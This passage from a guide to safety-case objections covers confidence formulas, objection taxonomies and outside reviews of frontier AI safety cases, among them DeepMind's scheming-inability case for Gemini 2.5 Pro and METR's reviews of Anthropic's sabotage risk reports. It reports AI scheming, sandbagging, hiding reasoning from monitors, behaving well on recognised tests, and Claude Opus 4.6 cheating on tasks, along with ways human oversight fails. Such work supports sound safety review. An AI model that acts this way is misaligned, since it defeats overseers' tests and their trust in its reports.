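| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | No tests in hail, which occurs in 1 encounter in a million |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and combined severity | Ten untested conditions, each as rare as hail |
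| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind together are below the threshold | Spelling mistakes in the testers' comments |

A finished case can contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a group. Bloomfield and Rushby remark of minor doubts that "10 might be OK, but not 100". If the carmaker's detector missed everyone in hail, its miss rate would rise by 0.000001. Ten such conditions would use a fifth of the carmaker's margin of 0.00005, and a hundred would use twice the margin. Rainy nights alone could exceed the margin, so the carmaker could not accept the doubt about them without more evidence.

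The criterion therefore still rules something out. It would also have made the Nimrod's hazard H73 difficult to accept, because the worst consequence was the loss of the aircraft and everyone on board. The project team would have needed good evidence that a fire was extremely unlikely before treating the hazard as a residual doubt.

But Bloomfield and Rushby do not say where the threshold should be, and most doubts are harder to quantify than the one about hail. A developer under pressure could raise the threshold or underestimate the likelihood. The threshold should therefore be set before anyone knows which doubts will remain. It also matters who may accept those doubts.

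### Taxonomies and Defeater Cards

Reviewers who want to search more thoroughly can start from a list of common objections. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections into seven categories, with examples from small drones. The team searched two decades of literature and found usable objections to six safety arguments in 10 papers. Two members labelled the objections independently, and the team then settled on the categories.

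| Category | Example of an objection |
| --- | --- |
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights do not show that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Context | The wind may be stronger than expected and drain the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The training data for a wind model left out the effect of tall buildings |
| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
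| Structure | There is no backup transmitter |
| Adversaries | Somebody may jam the signal |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon may make the drone misidentify obstacles |

Both standard objections to the pedestrian detector would come under the validity of evidence, a category that includes problems with machine learning, drifting data, poor metrics and tests that omit relevant conditions.

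The last example in the table, "Something unforeseen may happen", is less helpful because it applies to every system and no evidence could refute it. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, it would leave the top claim permanently unsupported. A reviewer should replace it with an objection that somebody can investigate, such as "the team did not look for hazards systematically" or "the share of unseen situations is too high".

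Six arguments are a small sample, and the categories overlap. Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on a drone safety case of their own, but have not tested whether it helps other reviewers find more objections. They also warn that a checklist may discourage people from thinking of anything not on it.

Gohar and colleagues proposed Defeater Cards in 2026 as a way to describe objections that have already been found. One example card describes an objection to the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. According to the card, when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone alternated between "avoid" and "ignore". This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the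 sun, but it is not available on every airframe, and the card lists missing an aircraft as a remaining risk.

This gives a reviewer much more to examine than "the sensors may disagree". It also makes oddities easier to notice. For example, according to the card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a requirement to act within 2 seconds, but only delays of more than 2 seconds would break it.

Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, covering seven systems. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out serious objections, or documents many trivial ones, to make a case look robust. A developer could inflate a case's i|n score the same way. Their suggested remedies include using outside assessors and drawing objections automatically from logs and records of past failures, which are harder for an author to select.

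### Objections written by language models

Writing objections is laborious, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. Gohar's group and a team led by Viger both published experiments in 2024. In their taxonomy paper, Gohar and colleagues call the approach promising, but report that it covers only some types of objection, depends on human judgement and is prone to hallucinations. Models have improved a lot since then, so these weaknesses are probably smaller now.

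Anyone who uses such a tool needs to know what share of its objections are false alarms and what share of real flaws it misses. Suppose a model writes 400 objections to the invented detector's safety case and 20 of them are sound. If each of the other 380 takes two hours to dismiss, the carmaker spends 760 hours on them, or 19 working weeks. That could still be worthwhile if one of the 20 prevents a death. But under a rule that lets any unanswered doubt block the top claim, the case stays blocked until somebody has worked through all 400 objections. It would be sensible to treat the model's output as suggestions, and to add an objection to the safety case only after a person has identified the step it challenges and given a reason.

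Missed flaws are harder to measure. Researchers can compare a model's objections with a list that experts have written, but that shows only whether the model finds what the experts already found. Planting flaws in a safety case would be a better test, as long as they resemble natural ones. Each run of the same model is likely to miss the same flaws, so running it ten times is not equivalent to hiring ten reviewers.

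### When to stop looking

Goodenough and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody will identify every objection, and that the best anyone can hope for is to find as many as is reasonable and practicable. They also cite earlier work by Bloomfield and others, in which confidence grows quickly with the first evidence and only slightly after that.

Reviewers can easily record how many hours they spent, but the total is hard to interpret because a thousand hours of checking cross-references may reveal less than a day with someone who has driven a night bus. Hours are most useful as a minimum requirement, to rule out a search that was obviously too brief.

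A decline in the number of new objections is more informative. If reviewers find 30 new objections in the first week, 12 in the second and 2 in the third, there may be few left to find, or the reviewers may be running out of ideas. A new reviewer with a different background can help to show which. Rushby recommends using several reviewers with different points of view as the most effective protection against confirmation bias.

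When two reviewers work separately, their lists can also give a rough estimate of how many valid objections there are, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose that one reviewer of the invented case finds 20 valid objections, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's objections, so presumably found about half of all there are, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. If only 5 had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 60, with 30 still to find.

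The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an objection the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. In practice, some objections are easier for everyone to find, and colleagues tend to think alike. Both increase the overlap between the reviewers' findings and make the estimate too low, so it is better treated as a minimum. Greenwell's study of industrial safety cases also suggests that a single review can miss many flaws.

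The severity of the possible harm should determine how much work goes into finding and answering objections. Aviation already does this. According to Rushby, DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the three levels below it. But Rushby argues that developers of less critical systems should not simply drop parts of the argument, because each omission leaves it open to an objection. They can instead accept weaker evidence, such as fewer tests. A detector in a slow delivery robot might need fewer rainy-night tests than the carmaker's detector, but if the robot works on rainy nights, somebody still has to answer the objection about them.

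The carmaker and its reviewers should agree on a stopping rule before the search for objections begins, or they will be tempted to stop when the launch date arrives. The rule might require at least two reviewers whom the carmaker did not choose, and a final round by new reviewers that produces no significant objection. If the new reviewers find one, the search should continue even if the carmaker can answer it within a day, because the earlier rounds missed a serious objection and may have missed others.

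## Putting numbers on confidence after an objection

Some objections are usually still open when the search for them stops. A label such as "unsupported" does not show how serious they are, so many researchers have looked for a way to express the remaining confidence as a number.

### Confidence and failure rate

A confidence figure is the probability that a claim is true, as judged by someone who has examined the argument for it, whereas a failure rate is a property of the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares the confidence figure to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster predicts sun, and 19 out of 20 such predictions have come true, the 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are rather than anything about the weather itself.

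Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The expected miss rate also depends on how bad the detector is if that claim is false, which the 90% figure doesn't measure. If the miss rate would then be 1 in 5,000, the expected rate is at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00011, just over the claimed limit. If it would be 1 in 100, the expected rate is up to 0.00109, about eleven times the limit.

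The "95%" attached to the carmaker's bound is different again, because it allows only for luck in the sample of encounters.

For claims that a system has no dangerous fault, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, connect confidence to failure rate with a simple formula:

chance of failure = chance of failure if there is a fault × (1 − confidence that there is none).

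If engineers are 90% confident that a system has no fault and want at most 1 failure in 1,000 uses, they need to show only that a faulty system would fail at most once in 100 uses.

### The sum of doubts

Suppose the carmaker's argument rests on five premises, and an assessor is 99% confident in each: the tests show a low miss rate, the log records every miss, the encounters were independent, the carmaker will install the version it tested, and the tests represent the operating domain.

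The argument fails if at least one premise is false. The chance of this is at most the sum of the five separate chances, since adding them counts any overlap more than once. The total doubt is therefore at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and confidence in the argument is at least 0.95. A reviewer then objects that no test covers rain at night, and the assessor cuts confidence in the fifth premise to 0.6. The total doubt becomes

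4 × 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.44,

which leaves confidence of at least 0.56.

Multiplying the confidences instead, which assumes that the premises are independent, gives 0.99⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.58. Bloomfield and Rushby expected reasonable estimates to lie between the two results, but the correct figure can be higher than both. If a single mistake by the test team could falsify several premises, the doubts overlap, and the total doubt could be as low as the largest single doubt, 0.4, which would leave a confidence of 0.6.

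If the premises together imply the claim, the probability that the detector breaks its limit is at most 0.44. It can be lower, because the claim can be true even if a premise is false.

Both methods give lower confidence to longer arguments. A case with 256 items of evidence, each held with 0.99 confidence, has a product below 0.08 and a sum-of-doubts confidence of zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to a small part of a cyberattack case, which concerns whether a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This part has only seven components, but each would need about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. With the paper's made-up starting values, which range from 0.6 to 0.9, the product is 0.17 and the sum-of-doubts confidence is zero.

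Deleting a branch of the argument, along with its evidence, raises the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and reply that people have to reassess the remaining steps after such a change, because one large step deserves less confidence than several small ones. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend either method for general use. They now prefer newer methods that take account of why the sub-claims support the parent claim.

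### Confirmation measures

The assessor's 0.6 was a guess. A confirmation measure can help to replace it, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One such measure comes from the same wartime codebreaking as the Good-Turing estimate:

Good's measure = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)].

Suppose for simplicity that the detector misses either 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on rainy nights, as claimed, or 1 in 100. The original 60,000 encounters included no rainy nights, so their clean record is equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, which means the tests provide no evidence for or against this claim, as the reviewer objected.

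The carmaker now runs 300 rainy-night encounters without a miss. The better detector would have a 74% chance of this result and the worse one a 4.9% chance. The ratio is about 15, and its logarithm to base 10 is 1.2. An assessor who started at 50% should now be about 94% confident that the carmaker has the better detector.

But the reviewer suspects that floodlights lit the track, and the assessor puts the chance of that at one half. If both detectors would have had a 74% chance of a clean record under floodlights, the worse detector's overall chance is the average of 4.9% and 74%, or about 39%. The ratio falls to 1.9, and the assessor's confidence falls to 65%. More encounters on the same track would hardly help, because the ratio cannot exceed 2 while there is an even chance that the lights were on. One undercutting objection can therefore remove most of the value of a large test programme.

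Bloomfield and Rushby use these measures because high confidence after reading the evidence may only reflect high confidence beforehand. Someone who was 95% sure that the Nimrod was safe before reading its safety case, and 95% sure afterwards, had learned nothing from it. Another measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares these two figures directly:

Keynes's measure = log [P(claim, given the evidence) ÷ P(claim beforehand)].

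The two measures can rank evidence differently. Keynes's measure is higher for evidence that raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 (0.26) than for evidence that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 (0.04), while Good's is higher for the second (1.04, compared with 0.95 for the first). Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to try more than one measure, partly because using Good's requires imagining that the claim is false, and they do not want any particular value to become a rigid test for accepting evidence.

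### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Subjective logic separates the two by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. Herd and colleagues give the standard formulas for calculating an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)

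disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W).

W is the prior weight, usually 2, and controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Adding part of the uncertainty (usually half) to the belief turns an opinion into a single probability.

After 60 favourable observations and none against, belief is 60/62, or 0.968, and uncertainty is 0.032. One counterexample lowers belief only to 60/63, or 0.952, and raises disbelief to 0.016. These values are sensible if the claim is that the detector will register the next pedestrian. But if the claim is that the detector never misses, the counterexample refutes it, and disbelief should be 1.

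The same problem affects claims about a limit. Suppose the carmaker discovers that two of its 60,000 encounters were misses. Belief falls only slightly, from 0.99997 to 0.99993, even though the 95% bound on the miss rate is now just over the limit of 1 in 10,000. The carmaker should instead calculate an opinion about the limit itself. Each set of counts corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible miss rate is. With the usual settings, the probability that the rate is below the limit falls from 99.8% to 93.8%. The mistake is to apply the counting formulas to the wrong claim, which is easy to do because they accept any counts.

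Users can also count the same evidence twice. Subjective logic combines independent sources that support a claim by adding their observations. If two analysts score the same 60 recordings and the carmaker treats their reports as independent, uncertainty halves to 0.016 even though no new encounters were observed. Herd and colleagues point out that safety arguments often break the independence assumption, for example when several performance figures come from one data set. Subjective logic has another operation that averages dependent sources, but the user has to know when to choose it.

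### Objections in subjective logic

Subjective logic can naturally represent the difference between rebutting and undercutting objections. Evidence of misses should increase disbelief, whereas the discovery that the tests omitted a condition should turn belief into uncertainty. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) formally defines objections and shows how belief, disbelief and uncertainty pass through an argument that contains them.

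The 2026 paper by Herd and colleagues requires a justification for each link from a premise to a conclusion, and an objection can challenge that justification, although the paper does not model objections itself. The justification consists of two opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. Suppose the carmaker is certain of its test results and gives the first opinion a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. When the reviewer objects about rainy nights, the assessor changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. Because the premise is certain, the conclusion takes the same values. Belief has dropped sharply but disbelief is still zero, which is appropriate for a detector that nobody has tested in those conditions.

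The second opinion needs more care. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues set it to complete disbelief, so that disproving a premise also disproves the conclusion. This is conservative, as they say, but it is also the fallacy of denying the antecedent unless the premise is necessary for the conclusion. If the carmaker's log turned out to be incomplete, the managers would see what looked like evidence that the detector was dangerous. If the second opinion were set to complete uncertainty, they would see that they had lost evidence of safety.

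The same example illustrates how much the choice of settings matters. Every link has a belief of 0.95, so belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence. Mixed evidence lowers it to 0.74, with disbelief at 0.05 and uncertainty at 0.21.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that no such figure shows how good the knowledge behind it was. Some tools base their figures on a count of objections. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes one that calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the objections to each goal and displays how many the developer has ruled out, such as 15 of 29. The result therefore depends on how people divide their doubts into separate objections, as the i|n score does.

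### Graydon and Holloway's study of twelve methods

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published the best-known test of these ideas. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the test covered 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian belief networks, in which conditional probabilities link the claims. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related method such as subjective logic, which allows part of a person's belief to stay uncommitted. Two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to each proposal's own published examples, recalculated, and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

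This can happen, for example, with a formula that averages confidence over ten hazards (an invented formula, not one of the 12). If nine hazards are at 0.99 and the tenth falls to 0 because somebody proves that the engineers have not controlled it, the average is still 0.89. The formula works well on examples where every hazard has similar support, and its author might never try another kind.

Graydon and Holloway also found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them in experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

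Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the 12 methods were meant both to measure confidence and to check whether the argument was sound. They check soundness first, by logic and human review, and calculate probabilities only for arguments that pass. This would catch the uncontrolled hazard, but they had not yet tried their approach on Graydon and Holloway's examples when they replied, and they have since replaced the formulas they were defending. Hafver and colleagues list other attempts to answer the criticism, including Wang and colleagues (2019) and Nešić and colleagues (2021).

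Because soundness is checked first, and an argument with an open objection is not sound, it should strictly have no confidence figure until somebody has resolved the objection or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's software lets users leave the affected claim's confidence unchanged, set it to zero or choose a value in between. The assessor chose 0.6 in this way, and the calculation then uses it to work out confidence in the top claim.

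*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone can reduce a qualitative judgement to a single reliable number.

### Probabilities from a panel of language models

In the same paper, Steve Barrett and five co-authors try to make those judgements more reproducible by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to instances whose answers changed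 little between rounds.

The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where its probabilities matched the outcomes better than the human forecasts did. They then asked it about eight objections to the inability argument about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven objections a 62% to 73% chance of being sustained, and gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that models might scheme to resist fine-tuning.

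Over ten repeat runs, the standard deviation for each objection was 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore fairly repeatable, but its estimates could still be wrong. All 50 experts were instances of the same model and probably shared its mistakes, so the spread is likely to be much smaller than it would be among human specialists. Weighting the experts by consistency also gives more weight to an instance that is consistently wrong.

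The paper then proposes an order for investigating objections. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. The rest get a score:

(probability of being sustained + gain in confidence if refuted) ÷ effort.

A developer can weight the three quantities differently. With equal weights and hypothetical inputs, the objection that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38. The objection that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should investigate it after the first.

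The gain in confidence hardly affects these scores because it is so much smaller than the probability. The paper recommends testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. More seriously, the score omits the severity of the harm, so an unlikely objection about a catastrophe could rank last. The calculation also assumes that refuting an objection raises confidence, although the paper leaves open whether it should do more than restore the confidence the objection removed.

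### Whether a number may decide acceptance

Bloomfield and Rushby think assessors should use these numbers to decide where to direct effort, not whether an argument is good enough. They say the absolute values "carry little significance", and use the numbers to compare different arguments for the same system, or different parts of one argument. In the detector example, restoring confidence in the fifth premise from 0.6 to 0.99 would raise the total from 0.56 to 0.95, while making any other premise certain would add only 0.01. The carmaker should therefore address rainy nights first, and this would still be true if the assessor had given the fifth premise 0.4 or 0.8.

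The case for letting a number decide is that a decision to deploy already implies that somebody considers the confidence high enough, and others can challenge that judgement more easily if it is explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby's own explanation of why aircraft certification works depends on such a figure. If c is the confidence that an aircraft type has no critical fault, and q is the chance that a faulty one fails on any flight, the probability of n flights without a critical failure is

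c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

This never falls below c, however many flights there are. If c is above 0.9 and there have been some flights without failure, regulators can have good grounds for certifying the aircraft. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas may not easily produce a figure as high as 0.9. They expect people to reach it through an overall judgement, which is harder to justify for a learned component.

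Hafver and colleagues propose assessing claims without numbers. They treat a claim as true or false only if they have strong knowledge about it, which requires enough consistent evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source and a sound method. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, and so is everything that depends on it. Their example is a learned tool that finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do. Experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is uncertain. They say nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains, although a developer may assume a claim if somebody can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

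This rule is no better than Assurance 2.0's labels at separating trivial doubts from grave ones. Hafver and colleagues show how to turn it into a probability, by giving the claim a 50% chance whenever the justification for the inference fails, but they warn against doing so because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. The detector example supports their warning. With four premises at 0.99 and a 0.6 chance that the tests are representative, their formula gives

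0.99⁴ × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.78,

compared with 0.56 from the sum of doubts. The judgements are identical, so a carmaker that needed 0.75 could pass or fail according to its choice of formula.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting numbers inside the claim when a decision needs an explicit figure. The limit of 1 miss in 10,000 can help decide whether to accept the detector, because testers can check it and a critic has to dispute the tests or the arithmetic. No test could show that the assessor's 0.6 was wrong, but the carmaker can sometimes replace a figure like that with one that people can check, such as a measured miss rate on rainy nights.

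## What happened when frontier AI safety cases were challenged

Outsiders have reviewed several safety cases for frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), mostly grading the arguments in words instead of numbers. One team worked from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports and saw confidential material.

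### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches. Let H mean that the model could cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is working. The argument is:

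If H, then S and A.

Not S, or not A.

Therefore, not H.

The logic is valid, and it means the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. The chance that both judgements are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If either ability alone were enough for severe harm, the developer would have to rule out both, and the chance that at least one judgement is wrong would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

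Barrett and colleagues objected that one ability might be enough. A model without situational awareness could still do harm if its operators supplied the information it lacked, and a model without stealth could do harm openly if the people around it cooperated. They recommended that the case rule out both abilities. The two judgements are also not independent, because the model would look weak in both stealth and situational awareness if the testers failed to draw out its full ability or if it deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging").

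### Six reviewers and four person-months

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, and one of its two developers, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote the review, so the team was not neutral about the method. Following Leveson, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, and their notes from that first reading already contained many of the objections they later developed.

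The reviewers had trouble working out what the case covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the claim's broad wording to be deliberate, because Google DeepMind expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

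### Counterexamples to the main premise

Google DeepMind argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it. One counterexample refutes a general premise like this, and Barrett and colleagues offered two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody at either company needed to hide anything to cause this harm, because they had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

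Knight Capital's loss is less than half the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, so by that definition it does not refute the premise. CrowdStrike is a better example because the reviewers put losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives a figure of "up to" £2.3 billion. Google DeepMind could still reply that neither incident counts, because another of its papers defines severe harms as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. The safety case itself does not define severe harm, so whether the counterexamples succeed depends on which definition is used.

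The premise had little support. In its diagram, Google DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. Google DeepMind also cited two papers as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also describes failures that don't require situational awareness. These gaps remove part of the reason for believing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, though they are not evidence that it could.

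### Moderate support in the tests, weak support in deployment

The reviewers also rated how strongly the test results supported the claims, using five verbal grades from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They decided against publishing numerical confirmation measures because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grade |
| --- | --- |
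| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |

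The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation well could also fail them because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon.

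Only two of the five stealth tests provided much support for Google DeepMind's claim. The reviewers describe two of the others inconsistently, as nearly uninformative in one appendix and as weak evidence against the claim in another. Most of the tests also examined the model alone, but a deployed model has tools, memory and instructions that can add to its abilities. The two team members who did the grading found that it helped them think about the evidence, but they did not find the grades themselves useful.

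### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a reviewer's structured argument that the safety case does not justify deployment. It need not show that harm will occur. Barrett and colleagues built three counter-cases.

- **Evaluations.** The tests cannot show that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, because they are narrow, they overlap, nobody has ruled out sandbagging, and tests of outward behaviour are not enough for a decision with such high stakes.
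- **Human oversight.** The case does not say what the oversight consists of, and it relies on a comparison with human employees. AI systems work faster and produce more than people can realistically check, and human reviewers get tired and come to trust the systems they are checking.
- **Product assurance alone.** Even good tests of a model do not show that the organisation around it will keep the model safe.

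The counter-case about product assurance draws on the standards of conventional safety engineering. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices require more than product tests. They also want to know how the developer controls changes between versions, whether anyone has checked the test equipment, who can overrule commercial pressure, and whether the safety staff are competent. The reviewers also looked in the published material for the documents that normally accompany a safety case, such as a hazard log and a numerical risk target, and found none.

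Google DeepMind could reply that this standard is unfair to a research paper. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether anyone had used it to make one, and they describe its gaps as typical of the field. Their numerical benchmark is also extremely strict. They say systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no case based only on black-box tests could demonstrate.

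Evidence about the organisation also has weaknesses. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser and a formal sign-off, but neither prevented the accident. Still, the point about changes between versions is hard to dismiss, because developers update these models often.

### Objections that Google DeepMind had already raised

The review lists 20 objections to individual parts of the argument. Google DeepMind had already noted 10 of them in its own paper, including that its human comparison data were sparse and noisy and that developers might relax oversight for economic reasons. It still said that the case would hold in the near future.

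Barrett and colleagues assumed that Google DeepMind had accepted these objections as residual doubts, but they found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why the risks were tolerable. They therefore considered the case incomplete, held that nobody could accept the residual risk, and did not assess confidence in the top claim. Google DeepMind's openness about its doubts gave them more to work with, but listing known limitations does not meet the Assurance 2.0 requirement that an author justify accepting a doubt.

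The review cannot show how Google DeepMind would have defended its argument, because the reviewers had little contact with the company. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's documentation cites the case, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

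### A fictional robot maker inherits the case

A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), uses a fictional company to show what might happen when somebody builds on a challenged case. The company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. Its safety case has to address the risk that the agent schemes, so RobotCorp starts from Google DeepMind's case and the review of it.

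RobotCorp withdraws the justification it inherited from Google DeepMind for relying on oversight. It develops a separate claim about taking the agent out of use, and considers three challenges about timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's abilities during the period the claim covers, and the fact that switching off the agent would not remove its code from robots already shipped to customers' factories.

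The RobotCorp team reports that working through such questions changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. It proposes that the decision-maker should state what they do not understand and whether it matters. The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone. Its scenario depends on a published safety case for the underlying model, but the team notes that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases to customers.

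### METR's review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic's risk reports contain claims, arguments and evidence, much like a safety case. In a 2025 pilot report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it had already deployed, posed a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. It presented the report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy.

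METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. METR graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical ones but disputed several supporting arguments. For instance, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning, such as recognising a test, might never appear in the model's written reasoning. If so, Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

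METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them, and their absence from its reasoning is then poor evidence that it has none. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence, which no reviewer could have discovered from the published text, that the amount might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

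An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the weight of weeks without incidents

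METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk from misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's two main objections to the argument were that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

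METR supported the objection about alignment tests by pointing to misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. In its own measurements, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on a task, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it used different procedures for the two. If the tests had missed cheating, they might also have missed something worse. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

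Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show the limits of the model's abilities. Five originally said that the model could likely be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, or that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one in the survey holding that view. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

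While answering more than two dozen questions from METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a hidden side task. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in its review of the revised version. The significant issues it dropped were that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of misalignment and that it had not stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR's objections about recognising tests remained.

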